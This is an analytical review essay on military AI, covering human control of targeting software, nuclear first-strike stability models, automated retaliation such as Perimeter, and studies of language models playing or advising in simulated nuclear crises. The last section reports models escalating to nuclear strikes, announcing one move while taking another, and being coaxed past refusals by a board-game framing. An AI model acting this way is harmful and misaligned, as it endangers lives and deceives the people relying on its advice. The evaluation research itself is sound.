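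Amoroso and colleagues argue that the practice violated the legal duty to take precautions in attack, and that by accepting a 10 per cent error rate Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to strike people it had no right to target. This conclusion depends on the allegations being true and on reviewers having let the errors through. If the source described his review accurately, it is easy to believe that reviewers did let them through, because checking that a target is male can reveal that the software has marked a woman by mistake but not that it has marked a male civilian.

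### What would count as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" distinguishes real approval from nominal approval. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, when he called for rules on autonomous weapons. He wanted people to control individual attacks, and his group held that someone who presses a button without understanding the situation does not control the attack.

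Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision support. They argue that people who use such a system must be able to judge whether its interpretation of the data is correct, weigh its recommendations, foresee the probable effects of acting on them, and reject anything unsound. The person is there to catch the system's failures, and a reviewer who can't do that is not in control, even if she signs every order.

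In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that people should control weapons but objects to much of what others have written about meaningful control. He complains that the best-known early works hardly say what it would look like in practice. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and it must be possible to trace what it does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Wood thinks the first condition asks too much, because a thermostat responds to no moral reasons, yet its owner controls it. If a sick colleague visits and the owner forgets to turn up the heating, the owner is at fault.

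Wood also argues that some versions of the principle are a "ban in disguise". If a person had to control every attack as it happened, armed forces would have to give up anti-missile defences they have used for decades, because these have to act faster than people can. The rule could even cover older munitions that scatter many warheads over an area. He thinks people can exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and against what a weapon operates. If an anti-tank weapon can't distinguish tanks from farm machinery, its users can keep it away from farmland or launch it only at night, when farmers are not at work.

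Vagueness alone is a weak objection, because the law of war also relies on vague terms. It requires proportionate attacks and feasible precautions, and lawyers work out what those words mean case by case. The phrase UN negotiators now prefer, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", is not much more precise.

Wood's comparison with existing weapons is stronger, but it applies less well to decision support. The user of his anti-tank weapon already wants to destroy tanks, and the weapon carries out that intention. Targeting software helps to form the intention, since a ranked list may well convince a commander that a particular house ought to be bombed. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which users offload it, and an officer who approves whatever is on the list seems to be offloading it. The limits set in advance that Wood prefers could still help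 her. A commander could forbid the software to nominate anything near a hospital, or cap the number of recommendations that each reviewer receives in a shift.

Commanders have always relied on human analysts whose minds they could not inspect, and comparing those analysts with software does not clearly favour either. Commanders could question an analyst, and one analyst's bad habit would affect fewer targets than a fault in software that a whole army uses. But testers can run software on thousands of old cases, which no analyst would have time for.

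Armed forces could define control more exactly by measuring it. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether staff notice them. A targeting staff could similarly insert recommendations it knew to be wrong, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and record how many the reviewers rejected. It would also have to record how many good recommendations they rejected. Someone would still have to set a passing score, but a reviewer who approved nearly all the planted errors would clearly not be in control.

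### Training and design

The West Point result is the most encouraging evidence for training, although the cadets' other advantages could also explain it. The content of the training probably matters. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch, so a short course that mainly described what AI can do might increase reliance on it. Amoroso and colleagues want training to encourage scepticism about a system as well as skill in operating it.

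Practice with examples of a system's actual mistakes might help more than a general warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified tissue samples with an AI that always misjudged one kind of sample, and then worked without it. Warnings made them less likely to adopt the AI's error. But the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment also warned participants that it could be wrong, and they still deferred to it in most disagreements.

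Displaying the software's uncertainty could help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. Some people respond to information about reliability. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, had completed extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Among the public, testing made almost no difference (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). But this information described the adviser in general, and a reviewer needs to know about the case in front of her. A displayed percentage will also mislead her if the software is confident and wrong, for instance because it has counted one rumour as two sources. Explanations are not a reliable substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

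A second assessment is useful to the extent that it is independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments with an AI that made a consistent error. People who had worked with the AI kept making the same error after the researchers took it away, and extended the error to ambiguous cases. An officer who has used a targeting system for six months may therefore reproduce its mistakes even when she judges the raw image without it. Ideally, the second reviewer should have learned the task without the system, but such people will become scarce once everybody uses it.

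An easier safeguard is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. The experiments on aircraft and on remembered symbols both did this. Holbrook and colleagues' participants still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed, but the procedure left a record of every case in which the machine had changed someone's mind. An armed force could send those cases to another reviewer.

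Amoroso and colleagues also suggest slowing the process before high-stakes decisions. None of these experiments tested an imposed delay, but Holbrook and colleagues' participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and the extra time did not restore the missing symbol. A delay is likely to help only if the reviewer can use it to get more information.

The experiments also did not test whether having to write down a reason improves a decision. Reviewers who had 29 seconds for each recommendation would probably paste in a stock phrase. If they had 4.8 minutes, the form could include a space for one piece of evidence that the software had not used, and leaving it blank would show that the reviewer had none.

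## How speed and delegation change the incentive to strike first

An officer who doubts a recommended air strike can often wait for more evidence, but a leader who fears a nuclear attack may feel unable to wait, because the attack could destroy the forces needed to retaliate. Whether delay is safe therefore depends on what the state would lose by acting on a mistaken judgment and what it would lose by waiting too long.

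### A threshold for striking first

The earlier calculation about crisis stability becomes simpler if peace counts as zero and everything else as a cost. Let F be the cost of striking first, W the cost of waiting and then suffering the rival's attack, and p the chance that the rival will attack. Waiting costs pW on average and striking costs F, so a state gains by striking when

p > F / W.

If F is 60 and W is 80, a leader would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of an attack. If the rival then got better at finding the state's missile launchers, its attack would destroy more of them. W might rise to 100, and the threshold would fall to 60 per cent even though nobody had become more hostile.

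Two rivals can end up in a war that neither wants if both become readier to strike first. Suppose each would strike first if it thought the other at least 75 per cent likely to attack, and each puts that likelihood at 65 per cent, so both wait. If tracking software lowers both thresholds to 60 per cent, both have a reason to strike, although neither has changed its opinion of the other.

Secure forces prevent this. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who considered a nuclear balance stable only if neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation by striking first. When neither side can do so, F is close to W or above it.

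The model leaves out that each side would probably raise its estimate of p on learning that the other's threshold had fallen, which would make the danger greater than calculated. It also gives governments only two options, when they could send submarines to sea, call the rival, or prepare to fire only once missiles are on the way. Waiting may do harm even if no nuclear attack comes, for instance to a state that is losing a conventional war. Nobody knows F or W precisely, and some leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the result of the calculation.

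The model does help to separate three effects of military AI that are easy to confuse.

| Use of AI | What it changes | Does it need autonomy? | Does it need memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of attack | p | No, since a person can read an alert and decide | Minutes of readings for a missile in flight, months of reports for a rival's preparations |
| Surveillance of submarines and mobile launchers | W for the side under surveillance, F for the side that carries it out | Little, except in drones and sensors that work out of contact | Yes, because the system has to follow each target until a weapon arrives |
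| Faster operations | The time available to correct p | Usually, because much of the speed comes from removing approvals | No |

### Judging what a rival intends

Software can push p above the threshold even when it can only advise. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an advisory computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The bias from this selection contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

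Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that decision support is destabilising. He thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly hand nuclear weapons to a machine, but he worries that a tool they bought for a supporting role will gradually replace their own critical thinking, empathy and intuition. An assistant that interprets satellite images or drafts battle plans looks tactical, but its output informs judgements about whether a war is coming. People may also put less effort into a task they share with a machine, as they do in groups.

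Johnson also worries that governments may become less cautious if they believe a program can predict how a rival will react. A government may then risk a provocation that uncertainty would otherwise have deterred, and so bring about the crisis in which p starts to rise.

In a crisis, a state often sends mixed signals to show that it will fight if it must but would rather not. It might put bombers on alert while sending an envoy. Johnson argues that a program pursuing a fixed goal could misinterpret this combination because it cannot see the situation from the other side's position. Human leaders have also misread each other badly, so the relevant comparison is between leaders with and without the software, which nobody has made in a real crisis.

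Johnson predicts in his abstract that these tools "will be fundamentally destabilizing", but in the article he grants that they are not necessarily so and that the danger comes when planners treat them as a cure for human weakness. The weaker claim fits his evidence better. He also writes that AI could protect command networks against cyberattack, reduce mistakes caused by fatigue, and control drones that relay messages when satellites fail. Each of these benefits would lower the chance that a leader acts on a mistaken view of events or loses contact with the forces.

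He suspects that Chinese commanders may be especially prone to automation bias, because China has invested heavily in decision support and its doctrine stresses scientific planning. But investment is weak evidence that commanders trust these systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed writings by Chinese experts and found that many had misgivings about military use of insufficiently trustworthy AI. Those experts may not be the people who would command in a war.

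Qi (2021), in *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*, describes how AI failures can upset the balance. A model that fits its training data too closely does badly when an opponent departs from past behaviour, as a clever opponent will try to do. It may fail to distinguish a bluff from the start of a massive attack. If it mistakes a bluff for an attack, it raises p, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the state may ignore a threat meant to deter it. Qi adds that officers who cannot see why a system reached its conclusion may distrust it, which slows communication within a command and between rivals just when they need to bargain.

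### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Qi, of Peking University, argues that AI can be just as disruptive when it works as when it fails. Better analysis of sensor data and automatic target recognition could let a stronger nuclear power such as the United States track the smaller forces of a country such as China. AI might also allow conventional weapons to destroy nuclear ones, including missiles in hardened silos. A state under such an attack would have a strong reason to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, even if the attacker had not used any.

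He explains the deeper problem through the theory of repeated games. Two rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to hold back, because each can punish the other later. Second-strike forces guarantee that there will be a later round. In an invented example, restraint is worth 2 points a round, while a disarming strike is worth 10 points at once but ends the game. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round each time, a state can expect ten rounds, counting the present one, so restraint is worth 20 points and is the better choice. If the chance falls to 75 per cent, the state can expect only four rounds, so restraint is worth 8 points and striking is better. Unlike the threshold model, this account shows that a state might attack for gain even when it does not fear an attack.

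Analysts disagree about how much AI threatens these forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes drones that could watch mobile launchers continuously, software that could combine data from many sources in near real time, and sensors placed in advance at narrow passages such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean aimed to use machine learning to outperform people at tracking. But Horowitz doubts that these capabilities together would make a reliable disarming strike possible.

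Mobile launchers are hard to hit partly because they can move while an attacker identifies them, passes their position to a weapon and waits for the weapon to arrive. A launcher that drives at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is four times as large, so a system's hour-old record of the launcher's position is of little use for targeting. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, and a weapon that received updates in flight could follow the launcher, but the tracking and the communications would both have to survive until impact.

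The attacker also has to destroy many launchers at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of launchers. That is 60 per cent for ten launchers but 0.6 per cent for 100, of which five would survive on average. The same software could therefore put a small nuclear power in serious danger while leaving a large one fairly safe. Failures may not be independent, however. A decoy that fooled the recognition software once would probably fool it again, and an attacker could not rule this out beforehand.

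Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones have to be small and quiet, their power is limited, and they cannot easily send messages through water. Horowitz points out that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow passages, would require a very large number of sensors. Advances in batteries and miniature electronics would matter as much as advances in AI.

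These limits make a perfect strike unlikely, but W can rise without one. An attack that destroyed 70 of 100 launchers instead of 30 would leave the victim with far fewer options, even though some launchers survived. Horowitz also accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts assumed.

Qi's two arguments concern different quantities, and one system can have both effects. A tracker might find launchers well enough to frighten the rival, which would raise W, yet still misclassify a routine exercise as preparation for war, which would distort p. Qi doesn't establish how large either effect would be. He also mentions a stabilising use of AI, in war games that show leaders where an action might lead.

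### Less time to correct a mistake

Suppose a state would strike first if it thought the chance that its rival was about to attack was above 60 per cent. It receives a warning of an attack, and such warnings are right 70 per cent of the time. A leader who had to decide at once would strike. In 100 such cases, 30 of the strikes would start a war that the rival had not been about to begin.

If staff had an hour to check, they might find the innocent explanation in 24 of the 30 false alarms, and the leader would attack in only the other six. Waiting also carries a risk, because the rival might strike first in some of the 70 cases where the warning is real. Faster operations remove that hour, so the leader must choose between attacking on a possible false alarm and risking being struck first, even when the warning system is as accurate as before.

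Armed forces have good military reasons to speed up. Robert Work, who launched Project Maven, has spoken of operating "at machine speed" so as to act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz thinks a government facing an opponent that fast might fear that it could lose a conventional war before it had time to consider using nuclear weapons. It could then plan to launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. Either would protect it from sudden defeat but leave fewer chances to discover that a warning was false.

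This worry has limits. War plans already allow for rapid defeat, so speed is not an entirely new problem for nuclear planners. Detecting a launch sooner can also leave more time for judgement, as in the earlier missile-warning example, although moving forces sooner leaves the other side less time.

The replies are weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share the same command networks. If software speeds up a conventional campaign against radars and communications, the victim may lose part of its nuclear warning system within hours. It would then have to decide, with less information than before the war, whether the attacker had meant to disable that system.

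### Which states would accept the risk

Horowitz expects a state's willingness to use a risky automated system to depend mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from such a system, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal may accept occasional failures if the alternative is being unable to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues made the same argument in 2019.

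A state with ten launchers already has a high W and therefore a low threshold. If fear also leads such states to adopt unreliable warning software, alarms would be least reliable in the states with the most reason to act on them. Horowitz gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of countries that might be more tempted by automation.

Trust in the technology also matters, and Horowitz expects it to change over time. People tend to overestimate a new technology at first. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust should eventually match its performance. Too little trust can also do harm. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones, which probably hurt their army. A warning crew that ignored good software might fail to recognise a false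 alarm. The most dangerous time would be when people were enthusiastic enough to put a system into service while it was still unreliable.

The record fits Horowitz's argument only in part. American officials, who have confidence in their submarines, have been wary of automation. In 2016 the general in charge of US Air Force nuclear bombers said the planned B-21 would have a crew and he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. But Russia also has a large and varied arsenal, and it has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in retaliation does not by itself explain whether a state chooses to automate. He calls this an empirical question that later events will help settle.

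Leaders also have a strong reason not to delegate, because they want to decide for themselves. Horowitz thinks many predictions of disaster assume governments will ignore this. A leader who automates a launch gives up the option to hesitate, bargain or back down. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and they struggle to test machine learning well enough to trust it. On this view, fully automated warning is unlikely because the people who would have to approve it have the most to lose.

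History only partly supports that reply. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances. So leaders have been willing to give up some control when they had reason to fear that an attack would kill them or cut them off, but they gave it to officers who could still refuse.

A dictator may see that possibility of refusal as the problem. Horowitz and Johnson both suggest that authoritarian governments might automate to tighten control, because fewer people would then stand between the leader and the weapons. Johnson notes that China keeps strict central control, storing warheads apart from missiles, and that there was no evidence it had delegated launch authority to officers in case its leaders were killed. This wish for control could lead China either to reject automation or to prefer it to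 relying on officers.

An uncrewed drone or submarine could stay on patrol for months, which would make it harder to destroy in a surprise attack. This would lower W for a country with few weapons, but nobody would be on board to deal with a malfunction or question an order.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers often call Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had turned it on. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

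Horowitz's own article gives a somewhat different version, in which authority went to local commanders and the system fired communication rockets to notify them of the order to strike. If the official in the bunker had to decide, a person remained in the loop, though a junior one with nobody to consult. But if the rockets sent the order by themselves, the decision to strike was automatic once the system's conditions were met. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semiautonomous but also cite it as a precedent for automated launch.

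Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Johnson writes that its characteristics and capabilities remain unknown, although General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was operational. Perimeter was remarkable for the authority it could transfer, but according to published accounts it needed only a few sensor readings and one check on a communications link, with no machine learning and little memory.

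The argument for Perimeter is that it removes the reward for killing the enemy's leaders. Suppose an attacker thinks a surprise strike on the capital has an even chance of preventing retaliation. If the attacker's losses would be 20 without retaliation and 90 with it, F is 55. If Perimeter makes retaliation 95 per cent likely, F rises to 86.5. With W at 100, the attacker's threshold rises from 55 to 86.5 per cent.

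An automated retaliation system such as the Soviet Perimeter might also make a leader less likely to fire on an uncertain alarm, because he knows that his forces will respond even if he dies. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion, so a satellite that mistook sunlight for missiles could not have triggered it alone. In 2019, the American writers Lowther and McGiffin made a related argument. They proposed that the United States might need an automated response based on AI because they feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would leave too little time to respond.

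However, an automatic retaliation system could register an accidental explosion and a broken communications link as a successful attack, and a hacker might imitate both. A mistaken launch could not be undone. Submarines that can survive an attack also deter by threatening retaliation, and their crews can wait for days before acting. For a state with secure submarines, automatic retaliation would add little deterrence and a new way to fail. The case for it is stronger for a state without them, but such a state can also least afford an error.

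### Threats that a computer would carry out

Perimeter was for retaliation after a nuclear attack. A state could also automate a threat to get its way in a conventional war, which is the case Schwartz and Horowitz studied. They start from the game of chicken, in which two cars drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will probably win, because the other driver knows that only he can now prevent the crash. In the same way, a threat to start a nuclear war may be hard to believe while a leader can still change his mind, but easier to believe if a computer will carry it out.

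An experiment in Britain tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Every participant first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

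The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023 and on about 1,060 more in February 2024. The February version was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 they gave the scenario to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw both explicit threats in random order.

In the first survey, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent when the threat was explicit, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when humans controlled it, and 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human-controlled one. In the second survey, participants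 still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs reacted differently. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to show that automation had an effect. But MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

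Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down before an unprecedented machine. The difference was small, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and with 117 participants it could be due to chance.

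The public also thought a mistaken launch was more likely under automation, by about 13 percentage points in the first survey, though the MPs did not. This belief could make people back down, but in the threshold model it also raises p, which gives the threatened state a reason to attack the system before it can fire. The surveys did not cover that option, but they did show that explicit threats made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend on defence than the vague warning did.

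The experiment had intelligence agencies confirm the order, which also removed a difficulty that Johnson raises. A government cannot easily show a rival that its software is switched on and that nobody can override it. Citing the strategist Herman Kahn, Johnson compares this to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it from the window, so the rival doesn't know that the driver can no longer turn. The results are therefore best read as showing what an automated threat might achieve if the target believed it, and in practice it would be hard to make the target believe it.

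### Different ideas of deterrence

Even a rival that knows about a system may misunderstand its purpose. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) compares Western and Russian ideas of deterrence. In English, the word usually means discouraging an attack by threatening a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to restraining or holding back, and it can include acting early to stop an opponent from going further. Russian doctrine combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and information operations, in peace as well as war. Under its 2024 statement of nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

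Suppose Russia moved missile units and jammed a few satellites to make NATO halt a deployment. A Western program that classified such acts as the usual prelude to war would raise its estimate of p. If NATO then put its own forces on alert, a Russian program might classify the alert as proof that NATO had to be restrained more firmly. Both systems would be working as designed, and each side would think it was preventing a war. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as an escalation.

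The two sides could disagree about the software's purpose as well as about each other's forces. A state might install AI in its command centre to help its leaders keep up with events. Its rival, unable to inspect the program, could think it was a tool for planning a first strike and hurry to build one too.

Russian military thought also includes *reflexive control*, which means shaping what an opponent knows so that he makes the choice Russia wants. It requires a good understanding of how the opponent processes information. A program that always responded to the same evidence in the same way could be an easier target than a staff of analysts who disagree with one another, if Russia learned how the program worked.

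Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. Human analysts also assume that rivals think as they do, so the problem predates software. Software could make it worse by hiding the assumption inside a score, or reduce it by showing how the same troop movement looks under two different doctrines. Zatsepina acknowledges proposals of this kind but doubts that they would work without transparency and trust between rivals. That seems too strict here, because a government could use such a program to question its own judgement without its rival's help.

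### What each side believes about the technology

Qi observes that a nuclear power can upset the balance if others merely believe it has AI capabilities. This follows from the threshold model, in which p, F and W are all subjective estimates. If a government believes that its rival can find its submarines, its estimate of W rises and its threshold falls, even if the rival's sensors have never found one. Horowitz and colleagues likewise thought automation was more likely to be seen as improving attacks on nuclear forces than to actually improve them.

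A fearful government could respond in ways that make everyone safer, such as building decoys or keeping more submarines at sea. It could also adopt a policy of launching on warning, which would leave less time to identify a false alarm. The rival might be able to reassure it by proving that its own sensors didn't work, but the proof would reveal military secrets, and some officials might welcome the fear.

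Underestimating F could be worse. Suppose a government's tracking software appears to find 95 per cent of launchers during exercises but would find only 60 per cent in a war, when the enemy was hiding them. The government would discover the shortfall only after it had struck and the missed launchers fired back. Until then, it might put F at 40 when it was really 80. With W at 100, it would think a strike justified if the chance of attack exceeded 40 per cent, when the true threshold was 80 per cent.

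## How language models behave as advisers in simulated crises

A government unsure of a rival's intentions might ask a language model for a second opinion. To study what advice it might get, researchers put models in simulated crises and record their choices. In most of these experiments, the model plays the leader or picks from a fixed list of options, and no human has to decide whether to take its advice.

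### The King's College London games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026, King's College London) reports the most detailed experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states, Alpha and Beta, resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

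Payne wrote seven scenarios. Three had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. One of these tested an alliance, and two were versions of a contest between a rising and a declining power. The remaining four, which ended after 12 to 20 turns, were a race for rare minerals, a fear of imminent nuclear attack, a threat to overthrow the regime, and a standoff like the one over Berlin.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, each choosing from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the enemy's cities.

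Payne gave each action a number for scoring, but the models were given only descriptions of the actions. Surrender was −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and full nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

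Payne gives two accounts of what information the models received about earlier turns. According to one appendix, they received the complete history. According to another, they received a panel with the opponent's last five announcements and actions, plus a longer record of occasions when the opponent had gone far beyond its announcement. Entries in that record lost about 15 per cent of their weight each turn, leaving about a fifth after ten turns. The panel had no similar record of restraint. If the second account is right, a model on turn 12 would still have information about a betrayal from turn 3 but not about a conciliatory move from the same turn, which would make it harder for two sides to rebuild trust. The limit was a design choice, since an average game produced about 37,000 words of reasoning, which would fit in many context windows.

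| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games at least one side reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Fewer games probably included an actual strike, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war (1,000), but the accident rule raised its choices to that level twice, once from 950 and once from 725. Gemini chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent attack.

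No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. The models returned to pre-crisis positions in 6.9 per cent of choices, and their only other form of de-escalation was using less force. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves, a count that includes mere signalling.

GPT-5.2 escalated and won far more often when it faced a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline and won six of them. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one game out of six (counting its game against itself twice) and lost all four games against other models. In the regime game, it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th of 20, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A safety test without a deadline could have missed this. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges,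 so the threat of a coup may have influenced GPT-5.2 as much as the deadline did.

### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring gave the models good reason to escalate. Each action had a score, and territory moved in proportion to the gap between the two sides' scores. A diplomatic protest scored 3, all-out conventional war 100, and a limited nuclear strike 450. A concession scored below zero, so it lost ground unless the opponent conceded too. The models could not see these scores, but they could see who gained territory after each turn. Deaths did not count toward any victory condition, so a model that refused to concede may simply have been playing well under these rules.

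The rules may also explain part of Claude's behaviour. It often threatened to destroy cities but never did, and Payne sees this as a limit it set for itself. Under his rules, a threat at 850 counted as only 350 until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. After that, it counted in full and so gained more territory than a limited strike.

Some of the briefings pushed in the same direction. In the game about an imminent attack, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. In the earlier first-strike model, this amounts to setting the chance of attack close to 1 and making waiting far worse than striking, so a leader who believed the briefing would have little reason to wait.

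Payne also told the models that Beta's leader was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy, but one of the quotations he uses to illustrate this came from Claude, playing as Beta in a game against itself. Some of the lines he quotes probably resulted from his description of Beta's leader.

Still, the design doesn't fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under identical rules. Claude opened one game about an imminent attack by returning to pre-crisis positions because the intelligence was uncertain. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a game of 16 turns. With 21 games, the size of these differences is uncertain.

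### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 also took part in two studies that cast models as advisers. The first, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested nine models as advisers to a country whose leaders expected to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch won the game immediately. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and let each model choose an action only in the tenth. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win.

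Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and asked eight models to recommend a course of action in each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The models were not competing for a score. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers.

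Both studies asked models for advice, so calling a model an adviser does not make it cautious. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which difference mattered most, although the reward for launching is an obvious candidate. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The rates of nuclear use that Payne and Touchent report therefore apply to models in particular games and are not estimates of the chance that GPT-5.2 would recommend a strike to a president.

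In Jensen and colleagues' results, nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and were much more common than nuclear use. Answers also varied between runs. The researchers gave each model each prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

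Variation between runs matters more for an adviser than for a player in a game. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and she could then show her superiors only the answer she wanted. Consistent answers are not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

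The models' advice varied widely with the country receiving it. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and many of the answers they reviewed for China cited its policy of no first use. But an American staff that asked such a model to play North Korea in a war game might develop an exaggerated fear of attack.

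### What a few words can change

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early warning about these tendencies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the study's design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began either in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

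All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. That training seems to have helped the other models, although this version may also differ from them in ways that nobody outside OpenAI can see.

In Rivera's game, one model played every country, so it was always reacting to copies of itself. Payne had different models play against each other and let them announce one action but take another. Jensen and colleagues replaced the game with single questions about real countries. Elbaum and Panter kept Rivera's game but asked whether a user could reduce escalation.

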